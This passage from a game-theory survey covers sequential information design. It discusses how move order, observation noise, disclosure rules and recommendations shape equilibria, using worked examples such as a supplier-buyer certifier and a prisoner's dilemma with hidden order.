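The difference between the two payoffs is still −1, −0.25 or +0.5, so nothing changes when the agents act simultaneously. Full compliance is an equilibrium, because an agent who expects the other two to comply gets −1.5 by complying and −2 by refusing. It is also an equilibrium for no agent to comply.

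In an observed order, agent 3 still complies only if both others have. But if agent 1 has complied, agent 2 now prefers to refuse, because complying would bring in agent 3 and leave agent 2 with −1.5, while refusing leaves it with only the loss of 1 that agent 1 has already caused. Agent 2 also refuses if agent 1 has refused. Agent 1 would therefore be alone if it complied, so it refuses. The only subgame-perfect outcome is that nobody complies.

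The agents are better off, with 0 each instead of −1.5, but the designer has lost the equilibrium it wanted. An early agent still takes into account the later agents who would comply if it did, but their compliance is now a reason to refuse. The loss need not be as large as 1 per complier. Any loss above 0.25 is enough, because agent 1 is then worse off under full compliance than under no compliance, and its choice determines which occurs.

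An observed order can even do worse than simultaneous play in the smallest equilibrium. In the modified example, each other complier adds 1.25 to an agent's gain, so the gains are −1, +0.25 and +1.5. If we again subtract 1 from an agent's payoff for each other complier, sequential obedience still holds because it depends only on the gains. With a small chance of a dominance state, the designer can therefore still get nearly full compliance in every equilibrium when the agents act simultaneously.

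If the agents instead move in an observed order and know that payoffs are as stated, agent 3 complies if at least one predecessor has, and agent 2 complies if agent 1 has. Agent 1 therefore gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 by complying. If agent 1 refuses, agent 2 gets −0.75 by complying, which brings in agent 3, and 0 by refusing. Agent 2 therefore refuses, and so does agent 3. Since agent 1 gets 0 by refusing and −0.5 by complying, it refuses, and again nobody complies.

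Sato's outside-option premise matters because it ensures that an agent who refuses cannot benefit from keeping later agents from complying. Complementarity alone does not ensure this, since it concerns only the difference between an agent's payoffs from complying and refusing. Before publishing who has complied, a designer should therefore find out how other people's compliance affects those who refuse.

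### Blurred observation

The guarantee also depends on agents seeing earlier actions accurately. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studies situations in which one side benefits from moving first, such as when a firm commits to a large output so that its rival will produce less. He finds that even slight noise in what the second mover sees eliminates this advantage.

The same reasoning brings back "none comply" among our three agents. Suppose each agent sees each earlier action correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and everyone expects everyone else to refuse. If agent 3 sees two compliances under perfect observation, it has to accept that the others complied. Here, because it was certain that both would refuse, it attributes what it saw to error and refuses. Agent 2 does the same. Agent 1 can predict all this, so it has no reason to comply.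 The argument works however small the chance of error is, as long as it isn't zero.

In Bagwell's setting, noise threatens the outcome that the first mover wants. Here full compliance survives as an equilibrium, because agents who are sure that everyone complies will likewise dismiss an apparent refusal as noise. But the designer can no longer be sure that the agents will play that equilibrium.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, object that Bagwell's conclusion holds only for pure strategies. They show that his game always has a mixed-strategy equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation when the noise is small. If the first mover's action is slightly unpredictable, the second mover has a reason to respond to what it sees. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend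 the analysis to many leaders and followers. They find that a particular subgame-perfect equilibrium may not survive small noise, but at least one subgame-perfect outcome does, except for special payoffs.

These replies show that a good equilibrium exists, which we already knew for our agents. A designer who wants a guarantee has to know whether people would end up in the bad one. Schlag (2001) analyzes Bagwell's game under a wide variety of evolutionary and learning processes, and almost all of them allow the bad equilibrium, in which the first mover has no advantage.

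A little doubt about the agents can restore the guarantee, because the bad equilibrium requires agent 3 to be certain that nobody would comply. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of complying regardless, perhaps because it has no costs, and observers misread an action 0.1 per cent of the time. In 100,000 cases, agent 1 would comply in 1,000, and observers would correctly see 999 of these. It would refuse in the other 99,000, and 99 of those would look like compliance. An observer who sees compliance should therefore be 91 per cent sure that agent 1 complied.

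After seeing two compliances, agent 3 expects about 1.8 others to have complied, which is more than the 4/3 it needs. So it complies, which gives agent 2 a reason to follow agent 1, and agent 1 a reason to start. "None comply" is then no longer an equilibrium. But if the error rate is also 1 per cent, an apparent compliance is as likely to be a mistake as not. Agent 3 then expects only one other complier and refuses, so "none comply" remains an equilibrium. The error rate has to be small compared with the chance that somebody complies for reasons of its own. A designer who can't change that chance may still be able to make the observation more accurate, for example by having someone verify each action before announcing it.

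It also matters whether agents can improve their own view of earlier actions. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second mover pay for a more precise signal of the first mover's action. This game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium that fully preserves the value of moving first. Pelosse's players are rivals in a contest, so the result does not carry over directly to agents who want to act together.

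*Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment testing Bagwell's prediction that the advantage disappears. It used four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's example, which differed in how accurately the second mover learned the first mover's choice, and found no support for the prediction among experienced players. This suggests that people tend to believe what they see even when theory allows them to dismiss it, which would help our designer. But players in that game were not trying to coordinate, and a second mover who wrongly trusted a signal did not risk being the only one to comply.

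### Long chains and many agents

With three agents, agent 1 has to trust that agent 2 will reason correctly about agent 3, but with fifty it has to trust a chain of forty-nine successors, each relying on the next. Equilibria that depend on so much backward reasoning deserve suspicion. *Informational Puts* cites work by Aghion and others showing that a well-known family of mechanisms based on subgame perfection is not robust to small amounts of imperfect information.

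The chain of reasoning here is more robust than in the private-message scheme, because agents see earlier agents comply as predicted. An agent near the end has seen nearly everyone comply and has to reason about only a few successors. Unlike in the flood-wall example, agent 1 also doesn't have to predict what the others would do if it refused, because it would get 0 whatever they did.

The risk of mistakes by later agents can also deter the first agent from complying. Suppose a project gives each complier 0.5 if everyone complies and −1 if anyone does not, and each agent who means to comply fails to do so 2 per cent of the time. Agent 1 is willing to comply if the chance that all its successors comply is at least 2/3. Since 0.98²⁰ is just over 2/3, it can have up to 20 successors before the risk is too high. If the failure rate is 5 per cent, the limit is seven.

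This difficulty would also arise if the agents acted simultaneously, because each of them would need the same 2/3 chance that all the others succeed. When agents move in order and see what happened before them, only agent 1 bears the full risk. The eleventh of 21 agents, for example, has already seen ten succeed and has an 82 per cent chance that the remaining ten will too.

Long chains are also much more robust if the project can do without a few agents. Suppose that 100 agents move in order, and that an agent's gain from complying rises evenly from −1 if it complies alone to 0.5 if everyone does. With the same 2 per cent failure rate, agent 1 can expect about 97 of the other 99 to comply, for a gain of about 0.47. An agent who sees one failure will still comply, because it can expect far more than the 66 others it needs to break even.

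Having many agents does more harm when they can choose when to act. Gale considers players who see only how many have invested, and whose attempts to invest sometimes fail at random. Revenue depends on how many had invested by the previous period, so the first investors initially make a loss. He looks at equilibria in which a player's payoff never falls as more of the others invest. At any given point in such an equilibrium, nobody invests if the number of players is large enough.

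Without random failures, there is an equilibrium in which just enough players invest on the first date, because each knows that if it holds back, the rest will too. With random failures, one player's decision is hard to detect amid the chance variation in everyone else's, so a player no longer expects its early investment to prompt others to invest. Each player therefore does better to wait a period. An agent with a fixed turn isn't tempted to wait, because it gets no second chance if it refuses.

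### Successors with unknown preferences

Agent 1 also had to know what its successors wanted. *Coordination Cascades* (Eaton and Krause, 2005) drops this requirement. In its model, people choose one of two products in turn, and each sees all earlier choices. Everyone has a private preference for one product but also benefits when others choose the same product as they do. People know their own preference and the size of these benefits, but not how many people prefer each product. If everyone chose simultaneously, there would be two equilibria, one where everyone chooses the first product and one where everyone chooses the second. Neither is better for everyone, because each is best for the people who prefer that product.

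Eaton and Krause solve the model backwards from the last person. Each person uses earlier choices to estimate what later people will prefer. One product may get so far ahead that the next person and everyone after her choose it regardless of their own preferences. Eaton and Krause call this a coordination cascade.

With 30 people, and a benefit from full coordination 2.5 times as large as the private preference, the first three follow their own tastes and everyone after them joins the majority, so at most one person ends up with the minority product. If the benefit is only 1.5 times as large, a cascade can start with the sixth person only if at least four of the first five have made the same choice. This happens 37.5 per cent of the time if each person is equally likely to be of either type. Otherwise, the next chance for a cascade is with the tenth person, if at least seven of the first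 nine have made the same choice. Eaton and Krause conclude that people coordinate well when it matters most, though rarely perfectly.

An observed order thus helps people agree, but not necessarily on what the designer wants. In the case with the larger benefit, the tastes of the first three people decide what everyone else chooses. If types are equally common and the order is random, a designer who favours one product gets it half the time. If the designer can identify two people who already prefer that product and place them among the first three, the remaining 27 will choose it too, though the third early mover may not.

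## Choosing what later agents learn about earlier actions

In the previous section, later agents saw what earlier agents had done. The designer can also hide an action, or report only one fact about it. Sometimes the designer does best by reporting whether the agent followed the advice, without revealing what the advice was.

### A supplier, a buyer and a certifier

Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, give a two-agent example in which the actions are labeled only by letters. We can treat agent 1 as a supplier who makes a part carefully (T) or carelessly (B), and agent 2 as a buyer who then accepts the part (L) or rejects it (R). In each cell, the supplier's payoff comes first.

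| | Buyer accepts (L) | Buyer rejects (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work (T) | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Careless work (B) | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The supplier gets 1 more from careless work than from careful work, whatever the buyer does. The buyer gets 1 for certain by rejecting, so it accepts only if the probability of careful work is at least one half. The designer is a certifier who sees how the supplier makes the part and wants to maximize the supplier's payoff.

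If the buyer learns nothing about the supplier's work, the supplier is careless. The buyer expects this and rejects the part, so each gets 1. If the certifier shows the buyer how the supplier made the part, the buyer accepts careful work and rejects careless work. The supplier then gets 2 by being careful and 1 by being careless, so it is careful, and the buyer also gets 2.

The certifier can do better still by tossing a fair coin before production to decide whether to privately tell the supplier to work carefully or carelessly. Afterwards it tells the buyer only whether the supplier followed the advice. The buyer accepts if the supplier complied and rejects otherwise.

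| Advice to the supplier | Payoff from complying | Payoff from disobeying |
|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 2 | 1 |
| Work carelessly | 3 | 0 |

The supplier therefore follows either piece of advice. A buyer who hears that the supplier complied knows there is a one-half probability that the work was careful. Accepting gives the buyer an average of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as rejecting, so the buyer is willing to accept. On average, the supplier gets 2.5 and the buyer gets 1.

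No disclosure rule can give the supplier more than 2.5. In every cell of the payoff table, the supplier's payoff plus half the buyer's is at most 3, so the same bound holds for their average payoffs. The buyer can always get 1 by rejecting, so its average payoff is at least 1, and the supplier's is at most 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

The supplier can never sell a careless part if the buyer can see the work. If the buyer learns only whether the supplier followed the certifier's instructions, the supplier can sell careless parts that the certifier told it to make, but it loses the sale if it is careless without permission.

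The advice has to be private and random. A report of compliance would reveal the action if the buyer knew what the certifier had advised, or could infer it because the certifier always advised careful work.

The certifier persuades the buyer much as the prosecutor persuaded the judge, by mixing good cases with as many bad ones as the listener will tolerate. But the certifier's own advice determines the share of careful work, whereas the share of guilty defendants was fixed. The certifier must also commit to its reporting rule in advance, because once a supplier has disobeyed, a certifier that favours the supplier would rather report that it complied. If the buyer expected such false reports, it would ignore the certificate and each agent would be back to 1.

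Makris and Renou (2018), in *Information design in multi-stage games*, an earlier presentation of this work, list every outcome that some disclosure rule can produce here. Writing μ for the probability of each pair of actions, the conditions are

μ(T, L) ≥ μ(B, L), μ(B, R) ≥ μ(T, R) and μ(T, L) ≥ μ(T, R).

The first two conditions make the buyer willing to follow advice to accept and advice to reject. The third makes the supplier willing to work carefully when told to, given that it will lose the sale if it disobeys. Because the conditions are linear, a designer with a different aim can find its best outcome by linear programming. For example, a certifier who wanted the buyer to reject careful work could achieve this at most a third of the time, because (T, L) and (B, R) must each be at least as likely.

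### Obedience at every history

Makris and Renou's general theory starts from a base game, which fixes the payoffs, the order of moves and what the agents learn without the designer's help. At each of several stages, agents receive private signals and choose actions, which may affect later states. The designer can give them additional signals about anything that has happened so far, but cannot change the base game.

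A history is a record of everything that has happened up to some point. At every history the designer may recommend an action to each agent about to move, and the recommendation can depend on the whole history, including whether earlier agents complied. The obedience condition requires that, for each agent i,

i's expected payoff from always complying ≥ i's expected payoff from any other plan,

given that all the others always comply. A plan says what i will do after each sequence of recommendations and actions of its own. The condition has to cover whole plans because disobeying twice may pay even when disobeying once does not.

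If i disobeys, the others also comply with the recommendations that the designer sends in response, so the payoff on the right includes their reaction. When the certifier advises careful work, the supplier gets 2 from complying and 1 from disobeying. Under simultaneous obedience, disobeying would give it 3, because the buyer would accept the part either way.

This condition is obedience at every history, which we discussed earlier for a single listener. Makris and Renou's main theorem is that an outcome satisfies this condition exactly when it can arise in a Bayes–Nash equilibrium of the base game with some additional signals. If the game has only one stage, the theorem reduces to Bergemann and Morris's result about simultaneous obedience.

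For one direction of the proof, suppose a set of recommendations satisfies obedience. The designer can use the recommendations as the additional signals, and complying is then an equilibrium. For the other direction, suppose the agents are playing an equilibrium with arbitrary additional signals. Imagine a mediator who knows everything that has happened, generates those signals privately, works out what each agent would do in response and tells it only that action. Each agent now has less information with which to plan a deviation, so it still can't gain by deviating.

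The theorem requires the additional signals to be about past events. In one of Makris and Renou's examples, an agent chooses between an action that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds one time in six. Suppose a signal reveals beforehand which of two equally likely cases the agent faces. In one, the first action is sure to succeed and the second is sure to fail. In the other, the first is sure to fail and the second has a one-third chance of success. The average success rates are still 1/2 and 1/6, but an agent who acts on the signal succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 2/3. No signal about the past could raise this probability above 1/2. If such a forecast is possible, the base game must include whatever the forecast is based on as a state that chance has already determined.

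The theorem can also help an outside observer judge whether someone's choices are rational. Makris and Renou consider a person who chooses twice among three actions, when two states are equally likely. The first action always pays 0, the second pays 1 in one state, and the third pays 1 in the other. Starting with the action that always pays 0 can be rational if she learns the state only by doing so. She then gets 0 followed by 1, which equals the total she would expect from guessing twice, at 0.5 per guess. An earlier test by de Oliveira and Lamba would classify her choice as irrational because it assumes that actions don't affect information.

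### Why advice about whole plans is not enough

We could try to avoid these histories by treating each agent's complete plan as a single action. The designer would privately recommend a plan to each agent at the start, and we could apply simultaneous obedience to those plans.

This method gives the wrong answer for the supplier and the buyer. The buyer observes nothing in the base game, so it can only plan to accept or reject. The supplier can plan to be careful or careless, and the payoffs are the same as before. Careless work gives the supplier a higher payoff whether the buyer accepts or rejects, so the supplier never follows advice to be careful. The only outcome that satisfies simultaneous obedience is careless work and rejection, (B, R), with a payoff of 1 each. The method misses the better outcomes because the buyer's advice must be fixed before the supplier acts.

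Giving each agent its advice later does not help if the advice still cannot depend on what anyone has done. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, a concept due to Forges, the designer draws its recommendations by lottery and reveals each one only when an agent needs it, so agents know less at earlier decisions. But the designer cannot change the buyer's recommendation if the supplier is careless against advice, so the outcome is again (B, R).

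In a communication equilibrium (Forges 1986; Myerson 1986), agents can report what they know to the mediator. The supplier's report does not help here, because a supplier who had disobeyed would claim to have complied. The designer can make the buyer's response depend on the supplier's work only if it observes that work directly or has a reliable inspector.

| What the buyer's advice can depend on | Highest average payoff for the supplier |
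|---|---|
| A lottery held before the supplier acts | 1 |
| The supplier's own report | 1 |
| What the supplier actually did | 2.5 |

The difference is smaller in games where agents see all past actions anyway. Makris and Renou show that if chance also settles all states and signals at the start, recommending plans works as well as recommending actions at every history. A plan can then include instructions such as "reject if you see careless work". Solan had earlier found that in a class of games where everyone sees past actions and states, a mediator who knows everything can achieve only the payoffs of extensive-form correlated equilibrium.

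If the designer can add any signals, the choice among these equilibrium concepts no longer matters. *Information design in multi-stage games* notes that extensive-form correlated equilibrium and Bayes–Nash equilibrium give the same set of outcomes when applied to the game with the added signals. The concepts differ only in how much they let a mediator contribute, and the added signals already include anything a mediator could say.

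The order of moves still matters, even with the same payoff table, because the designer can influence the supplier only if someone moves after the supplier. If the buyer has to decide before the supplier starts work, the supplier has nothing to lose by being careless. The buyer knows this and rejects, so each gets 1 whatever the designer discloses.

### When the designer also chooses the order

Doval and Ely let the designer choose the order of moves as well as the players' information. They use the term "coordinated equilibria" for the outcomes the designer can then achieve. While revising their paper, they found that Bruno Salcedo had already used the term in an early version of his work.

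To find these outcomes, they also reduce the many possible games to a standard one they call the canonical game. Chance or the designer settles the state, the intended actions and the possibly random order in which the agents move. Each agent receives a private recommendation when its turn comes and then acts once. As long as everyone complies, later agents receive the recommendations the designer originally intended. If an agent disobeys, the designer can tell the remaining agents to punish it.

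With two agents and known payoffs, Salcedo (2012), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, expresses the resulting constraint as an inequality. Let ν be the probability of the intended actions, and let f be the probability that agent i moves first when those are the intended actions. Let Wᵢ(a′ᵢ) be the lowest payoff the other agent can leave i with after i takes the alternative a′ᵢ. For every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative,

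Σ ν(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − (1 − f) × uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − f × Wᵢ(a′ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other agent's actions. If i moves second, the other agent has already acted and i's disobedience has no further consequences. If i moves first, the other agent can still punish it.

The prisoner's dilemma shows what this adds. Two suspects each choose whether to stay silent or confess. If both stay silent, each gets 5, and if both confess, each gets 0. If only one confesses, that suspect gets 10 and the other gets −10. Confessing is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so both confess when they act simultaneously. Both also confess when they act in any fixed, known order, since the second suspect will confess whatever the first does.

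In Salcedo's solution, a lawyer schedules the two suspects' meetings with the prosecutor. The lawyer chooses the order at random, keeps it secret, and advises each suspect to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, in which case the lawyer advises confessing. A suspect who is advised to stay silent gets 5 by complying. Confessing instead yields 0 if the suspect is first and 10 if the suspect is second. The two positions are equally likely, so confessing also yields 5 on average, and the suspect is indifferent, and so willing to stay silent.

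With these payoffs, each suspect must be equally likely to go first. If suspect 1 were more likely to go first, suspect 2 would more often be safe from punishment and would confess. If confessing alone were worth 8, either suspect could go first with any probability between 3/8 and 5/8. If it were worth 12, each suspect would need to go first at least 7/12 of the time, which is impossible. Because the agents can't all move first, the designer can't induce every outcome that the agents prefer to mutual punishment. In repeated games, by contrast, patient players can always punish each other in a later round.

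The supplier can get at most 2.5 even when the designer chooses the order, because the buyer can still get 1 by rejecting. Being able to choose the order is still useful, because the supplier would get only 1 if the buyer went first.

### Why choosing the order cannot hurt

If the designer expects the agents to play its preferred equilibrium, being able to choose the order in which they act never leaves it worse off than if they acted simultaneously. It can pick any order and tell later agents nothing about what earlier ones did. Each agent then has the same information and payoffs as if everyone had acted at once, so the designer can still induce every outcome that satisfies simultaneous obedience.

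The inequality leads to the same conclusion. When f is 0 for both agents, as if each acted last, it becomes the ordinary obedience constraint. Raising f never makes the constraint harder to satisfy, because the worst punishment gives an agent no more than it would get if the other carried on as planned. Salcedo finds that a designer can achieve every correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game this way, and sometimes other outcomes too.

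The flood-wall example, in which visible compliance led everyone to refuse, is consistent with this because the designer there had to show every action. If the designer hides the actions, full compliance becomes an equilibrium again. In the investment example, the average fell from 1.9 to 1.8 when firm 2 moved first, because firm 1 learned about the state from firm 2's choice. Hiding that choice brings the average back to 1.9, as long as the firms play the equilibrium the designer wants.

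These conclusions assume that the designer controls when agents act. Salcedo also considers a mediator who controls only the timing of its messages. An agent who meant to disobey could then wait until the mediator had gone, so the mediator could not choose a punishment to fit the offence. Punishments are also limited if deviations are public, because each must be a best response to what the offender actually did.

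### Contracts in disguise

Doval and Ely also restrict the games the designer can create. Otherwise, the designer could include a binding contract and call it a move. Under their three conditions, each agent must choose its own action ("no delegation"), know which action it is choosing ("know your action"), and have all its actions available when it chooses ("no partial commitments"). *Supplement to "Sequential Information Design"* (Doval and Ely, 2020) shows that dropping any one of these conditions can allow outcomes that the canonical game cannot produce.

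They illustrate the condition on partial commitments with payoffs from Myerson:

| Agent 1's action | Payoffs if agent 2 plays L | Payoffs if agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2 each | 2 each |
| M | 5 for agent 1, 1 for agent 2 | 0 each |
| B | 0 each | 1 for agent 1, 5 for agent 2 |

Suppose agent 1 can give up T before a fair coin decides who moves first. If agent 1 then moves first, it chooses M and agent 2 answers with L, which gives agent 1 a payoff of 5. If agent 2 moves first, it chooses R and agent 1's best remaining action is B, which gives agent 1 a payoff of 1. Giving up T yields 3 on average and taking it yields 2, so agent 1 gives it up and ends up playing B half the time.

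In the canonical game, T is still available when the designer recommends B. Agent 1 gets at most 1 from B and gets 2 for certain from T, so it would never follow that recommendation. It is willing to risk ending up with B only if it can give up T before the coin lands.

Agents must know which action they are taking, and this condition rules out something similar. In another example from the supplement, agent 1 can choose a move that will turn out to be either A or B, depending on a chance event it hasn't observed. A always gives it at least 1 and B at most 0.5, so it would refuse a recommendation to play B. But it will choose the combined move, because when the other agents can't be sure whether it played A or B, their reaction makes A worth much more.

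If one suspect in a prisoner's dilemma could delegate its choice, so that its action automatically depended on the other's, cooperation would require only that both prefer mutual silence to mutual confession, however tempting it was to confess alone. A designer who controls only information and timing cannot offer the suspects this kind of delegation.

The two theories hold different things fixed:

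| | Makris and Renou | Doval and Ely |
|---|---|---|
| Order of moves | Given | Chosen by the designer |
| Actions per agent | Possibly many | One |
| States | Can change in response to actions | Settled independently of actions |
| Information | The designer adds to what agents have | The designer chooses it along with the game |

The better approach depends on the application. Makris and Renou give the example of a central bank that lends through weekly auctions. The auction rules fix who bids when, so an analyst who doesn't know what the banks have learned should vary the banks' information and keep the rules fixed. Doval and Ely's approach fits better if an organiser can schedule the agents' decisions, as the lawyer does. It also suits an analyst who knows only the payoffs and wants to find out what could happen under any schedule.

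### What to believe after an unexpected recommendation

Punishments work only if the agent told to punish is willing to do so. In the certifier's scheme, the supplier is expected to obey, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the buyer should believe when it hears of disobedience. The supplier might have been careless when told to be careful, or careful when told to be careless. The buyer rejects the part if it thinks carelessness is at least as likely as care. This belief is natural because the supplier is tempted to be careless, but the theory does not require it.

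The certifier can avoid the problem by sometimes recommending rejection when nobody has disobeyed. Suppose that in 100 cases it makes these recommendations:

| Cases | Advice to the supplier | Advice to the buyer if the supplier complies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Careful | Accept |
| 49 | Careless | Accept |
| 1 | Careless | Reject |

A buyer advised to reject is now sure that the part was made carelessly, so it strictly prefers to reject. When it is advised to accept, careful work is slightly more likely than careless work, so it strictly prefers to accept. The supplier's average payoff falls only from 2.5 to 2.48.

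Salcedo uses this idea more generally. If the designer also recommends every punishment action in the normal course of events, agents who receive those recommendations can form their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and an agent told to punish need not know that it is punishing.

No belief can make certain other punishments credible. Suppose the supplier got 2.5 from a rejected careless part instead of 1. Rejection would no longer deter careless work, since following advice to be careful brings the supplier only 2. Suppose also that the buyer had a third action, a lawsuit that leaves each side with −10 however the supplier made the part. The certifier could tell the supplier to be careful and threaten it with the lawsuit, but the buyer would not sue, whatever it believed about the part.

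Under the Nash version of the theory, "careful, accept" is achievable because in equilibrium the supplier complies and the buyer never has to sue. But the threat to sue, like the shop's threat of a ruinous price war, is not credible, because a buyer told to sue would refuse and get 1 by rejecting instead.

Perfect Bayesian versions of the theory require agents to want to comply even with recommendations they don't expect. Makris and Renou handle this by limiting the recommendations the designer can ever send to each agent, at each private history, to a set called a mediation range. The agent must be willing to follow every recommendation in the set, given some belief consistent with Bayes' rule where the rule applies. The certifier would have to leave the lawsuit out of the buyer's mediation range, because no belief would make the buyer follow that recommendation.

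Their theorem still holds with this change. The outcomes that can arise in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium under some additional information are exactly those that satisfy the corresponding obedience condition. They prove this for two versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The first, weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, is simple and widely used, but leaves beliefs after unexpected events almost unrestricted. The second requires all agents' beliefs to come from one consistent system of conditional probabilities, so that agents disagree only if they have different information.

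The stricter requirement often rules out few outcomes. Salcedo proves that if no action is strictly dominated, the designer can use credible punishments to achieve every outcome of the Nash version. An action that isn't strictly dominated is a best response to some belief about the other agent. The designer can therefore arrange the game so that an agent told to punish takes the recommendation as evidence that the other agent did something that makes punishing worthwhile. The designer doesn't need to shape beliefs this way in the prisoner's dilemma, because the punishment is confessing, which the second suspect would prefer anyway.

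A belief that makes one punishment credible may conflict with the belief needed for another. In one of Salcedo's examples, the agents would carry out the necessary punishments only if they disagreed about who had moved first, in a way that no shared account of the game could explain. Mutual cooperation is possible if the theory allows such disagreements; otherwise, the only possible outcome is that both defect.

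### When simple recommendations are enough

So far the designer has sent each agent only a recommended action. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, ask when the designer could achieve more with other messages. Their model is broader because agents may also have private information that they have to report to the designer.

For Nash equilibrium, Forges showed in 1986 that simple recommendations and honest reports are enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove the same for perfect Bayesian equilibrium when all beliefs come from one system of conditional probabilities. The result can fail for sequential equilibrium, which requires the agents' beliefs to be the limit of those they would form by Bayes' rule if everyone, including the designer, made rare mistakes.

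Their counterexample has two agents. Agent 1 chooses A, B or C, where C costs it 3 and is never worthwhile. It then privately sees a signal, n or p, with equal probability. The designer chooses A or B, and agent 1 gains 1 if the two choices differ. Agent 2 learns only whether they differ, then decides whether to punish agent 1. Punishment costs agent 1 exactly 1, and it costs agent 2 the same amount unless agent 1 chose C and saw p.

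The designer wants to tell agent 1 to play A or B at random, make the same choice itself, and have agent 2 not punish. Agent 1 is willing to comply only if agent 2 will punish it for a mismatch. But agent 2 is willing to punish only if it is certain that agent 1 chose C and saw p.

With simple recommendations, the designer can never recommend C, because agent 1 would refuse. If agent 1 plays C by mistake, it will report whatever is least likely to get it punished, whether it saw n or p. A recommendation to punish therefore cannot make agent 2 more than 50 per cent sure that agent 1 saw p.

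The designer can solve the problem with an extra message, a "free pass", which it gives agent 1 only by a rare mistake. The free pass is a promise that the designer will almost certainly ignore agent 1's report, so agent 1 has no reason to lie. Agent 1 might then play C by mistake and truthfully report p, and the designer might mistakenly recommend punishment. If each of these three mistakes has probability 1/k, all three happen with probability of order 1/k³. Suppose agent 1 disobeys an ordinary recommendation with probability of order 1/k⁴. With k = 100, that is roughly one in a million for the three mistakes and one in 100 million for disobedience. As mistakes become rarer, a recommendation to punish becomes far more likely to have followed a free pass than disobedience, and agent 2 becomes certain that agent 1 chose C and saw p.

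In equilibrium, the designer never sends a free pass, but the possibility that it did makes the punishment credible. It is hard to imagine people reasoning this way about such unlikely mistakes. Still, a designer can find out what is achievable without working through these explanations.

The method uses what Myerson (1986) called codominated actions, which an agent would not take under any belief consistent with its own information and with others avoiding codominated actions in future. The buyer's lawsuit is a simple case. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that some system of messages can produce an outcome in a sequential equilibrium exactly when simple recommendations can produce it in a Nash equilibrium where nobody ever takes a codominated action, even after someone disobeys. The designer can therefore delete those actions and solve a set of linear inequalities. Myerson had proved the same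 result for a related solution concept of his own.

Simple recommendations are also enough for sequential equilibrium in several classes of games, including those with a single agent, those where agents have private information but take no hidden actions, those where agents take hidden actions but have no private information, and some where agents learn from one another. The free pass matters only when several agents have both private information and hidden actions.

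### Recommendations and bad equilibria

All of these results concern what can happen in some equilibrium. The certifier's original scheme has another equilibrium, in which the supplier ignores the advice and is always careless, and the buyer always rejects. This doesn't require the buyer to hold strange beliefs. The supplier happens to do what the certifier advised half the time, so the buyer sometimes hears "complied" and sometimes "disobeyed", and is right to reject in both cases. If the certifier instead shows the buyer the work itself, subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium and guarantees the supplier a payoff of 2.

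A designer worried about equilibria other than the one it wants may need to tell agents more than what to do. In *What it is to Obey*, Whitmeyer (2026) studies simultaneous games where agents don't know the state and the designer judges a disclosure rule by the set of equilibria it allows. He finds that recommending actions is always enough only if the designer judges each rule by its best equilibrium.

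In Whitmeyer's example, each of two agents has a target action. A coin toss makes one of them the leader, who gets 0 for hitting its target and −1 for missing, whatever the follower does. The follower wants to hit its own target if the leader hits and to miss if the leader misses. It gets 0 if both hit, 1 if both miss, −1 if only the follower misses, and −2 if only the follower hits.

Suppose the designer tells the agents their targets but not their roles. Each agent then gets 0 on average from matching the action it expects from the other, and −1 from doing the opposite, so "both hit" and "both miss" are both equilibria. If the designer also reveals the roles, the leader hits its target for its own sake and the follower does the same, so "both hit" is the only equilibrium.

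The certifier can also remove its bad equilibrium by saying more. Suppose that it advises careful work in 68 cases out of 100 and careless work in 32, and reports to the buyer as follows:

| Advice | What the supplier does | Report to the buyer | Cases if the supplier complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Complies | "The work was careful" | 35 |
| Careful | Complies | "The supplier complied" | 33 |
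| Careless | Complies | "The supplier complied" | 32 |
| Either | Disobeys | What the supplier actually did | – |

A supplier told to be careful knows that if it complies, then in 35 cases out of 68 the buyer will learn for certain that the work was careful and will accept. Even if the buyer rejects in all the other cases, complying is worth 2 × 35/68, or about 1.03. Disobeying is worth 1, because the buyer will see that the work was careless. The supplier therefore complies, however it expects the buyer to interpret "the supplier complied".

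The buyer can work this out too. It accepts when it hears "the supplier complied", because there are then 33 careful cases and at most 32 careless ones. A supplier told to be careless then gets 3 by complying and 2 by disobeying, so it complies as well. The supplier's average payoff is 0.68 × 2 + 0.32 × 3 = 2.32 in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It is 2 when the buyer sees every action and 2.5 when the certifier can count on its preferred equilibrium.

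The buyer accepts after either report, "the work was careful" or "the supplier complied", so a certifier who sent only recommendations would replace both with "accept". A buyer who expected every part to be made carelessly would then reject despite that recommendation, so a supplier told to be careful could no longer count on a sale.

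## Agents who do not know their place in the order

The lawyer who hid the order of two suspects' meetings kept both silent in a prisoner's dilemma. *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma* (Nishihara, 1997) had already found that players can cooperate without a lawyer's advice if they move in a random order and get only partial information about that order and about each other's actions.

### Two agents and one warning

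Suppose each of two agents can cooperate or defect. Each gets the reward R = 4 if both cooperate and the punishment P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets the temptation T = 5 and the other gets the sucker's payoff S = 0.

If two agents move in a known order, both defect, as the two suspects do, because the first cannot influence the second. In a longer line, the last agent defects whatever the others did, so the agent before it defects too, and so on back to the first. Our three agents avoided this in an observed order because the last one wanted to comply once the others had.

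Suppose the designer tosses a fair coin to decide whom to approach first and keeps the result secret. The designer warns the second agent if the first defected, and otherwise says nothing. Each agent plans to cooperate unless warned. An agent who hears nothing is then equally likely to be first or second.

| Place | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 |
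| Second | 4 | 5 |
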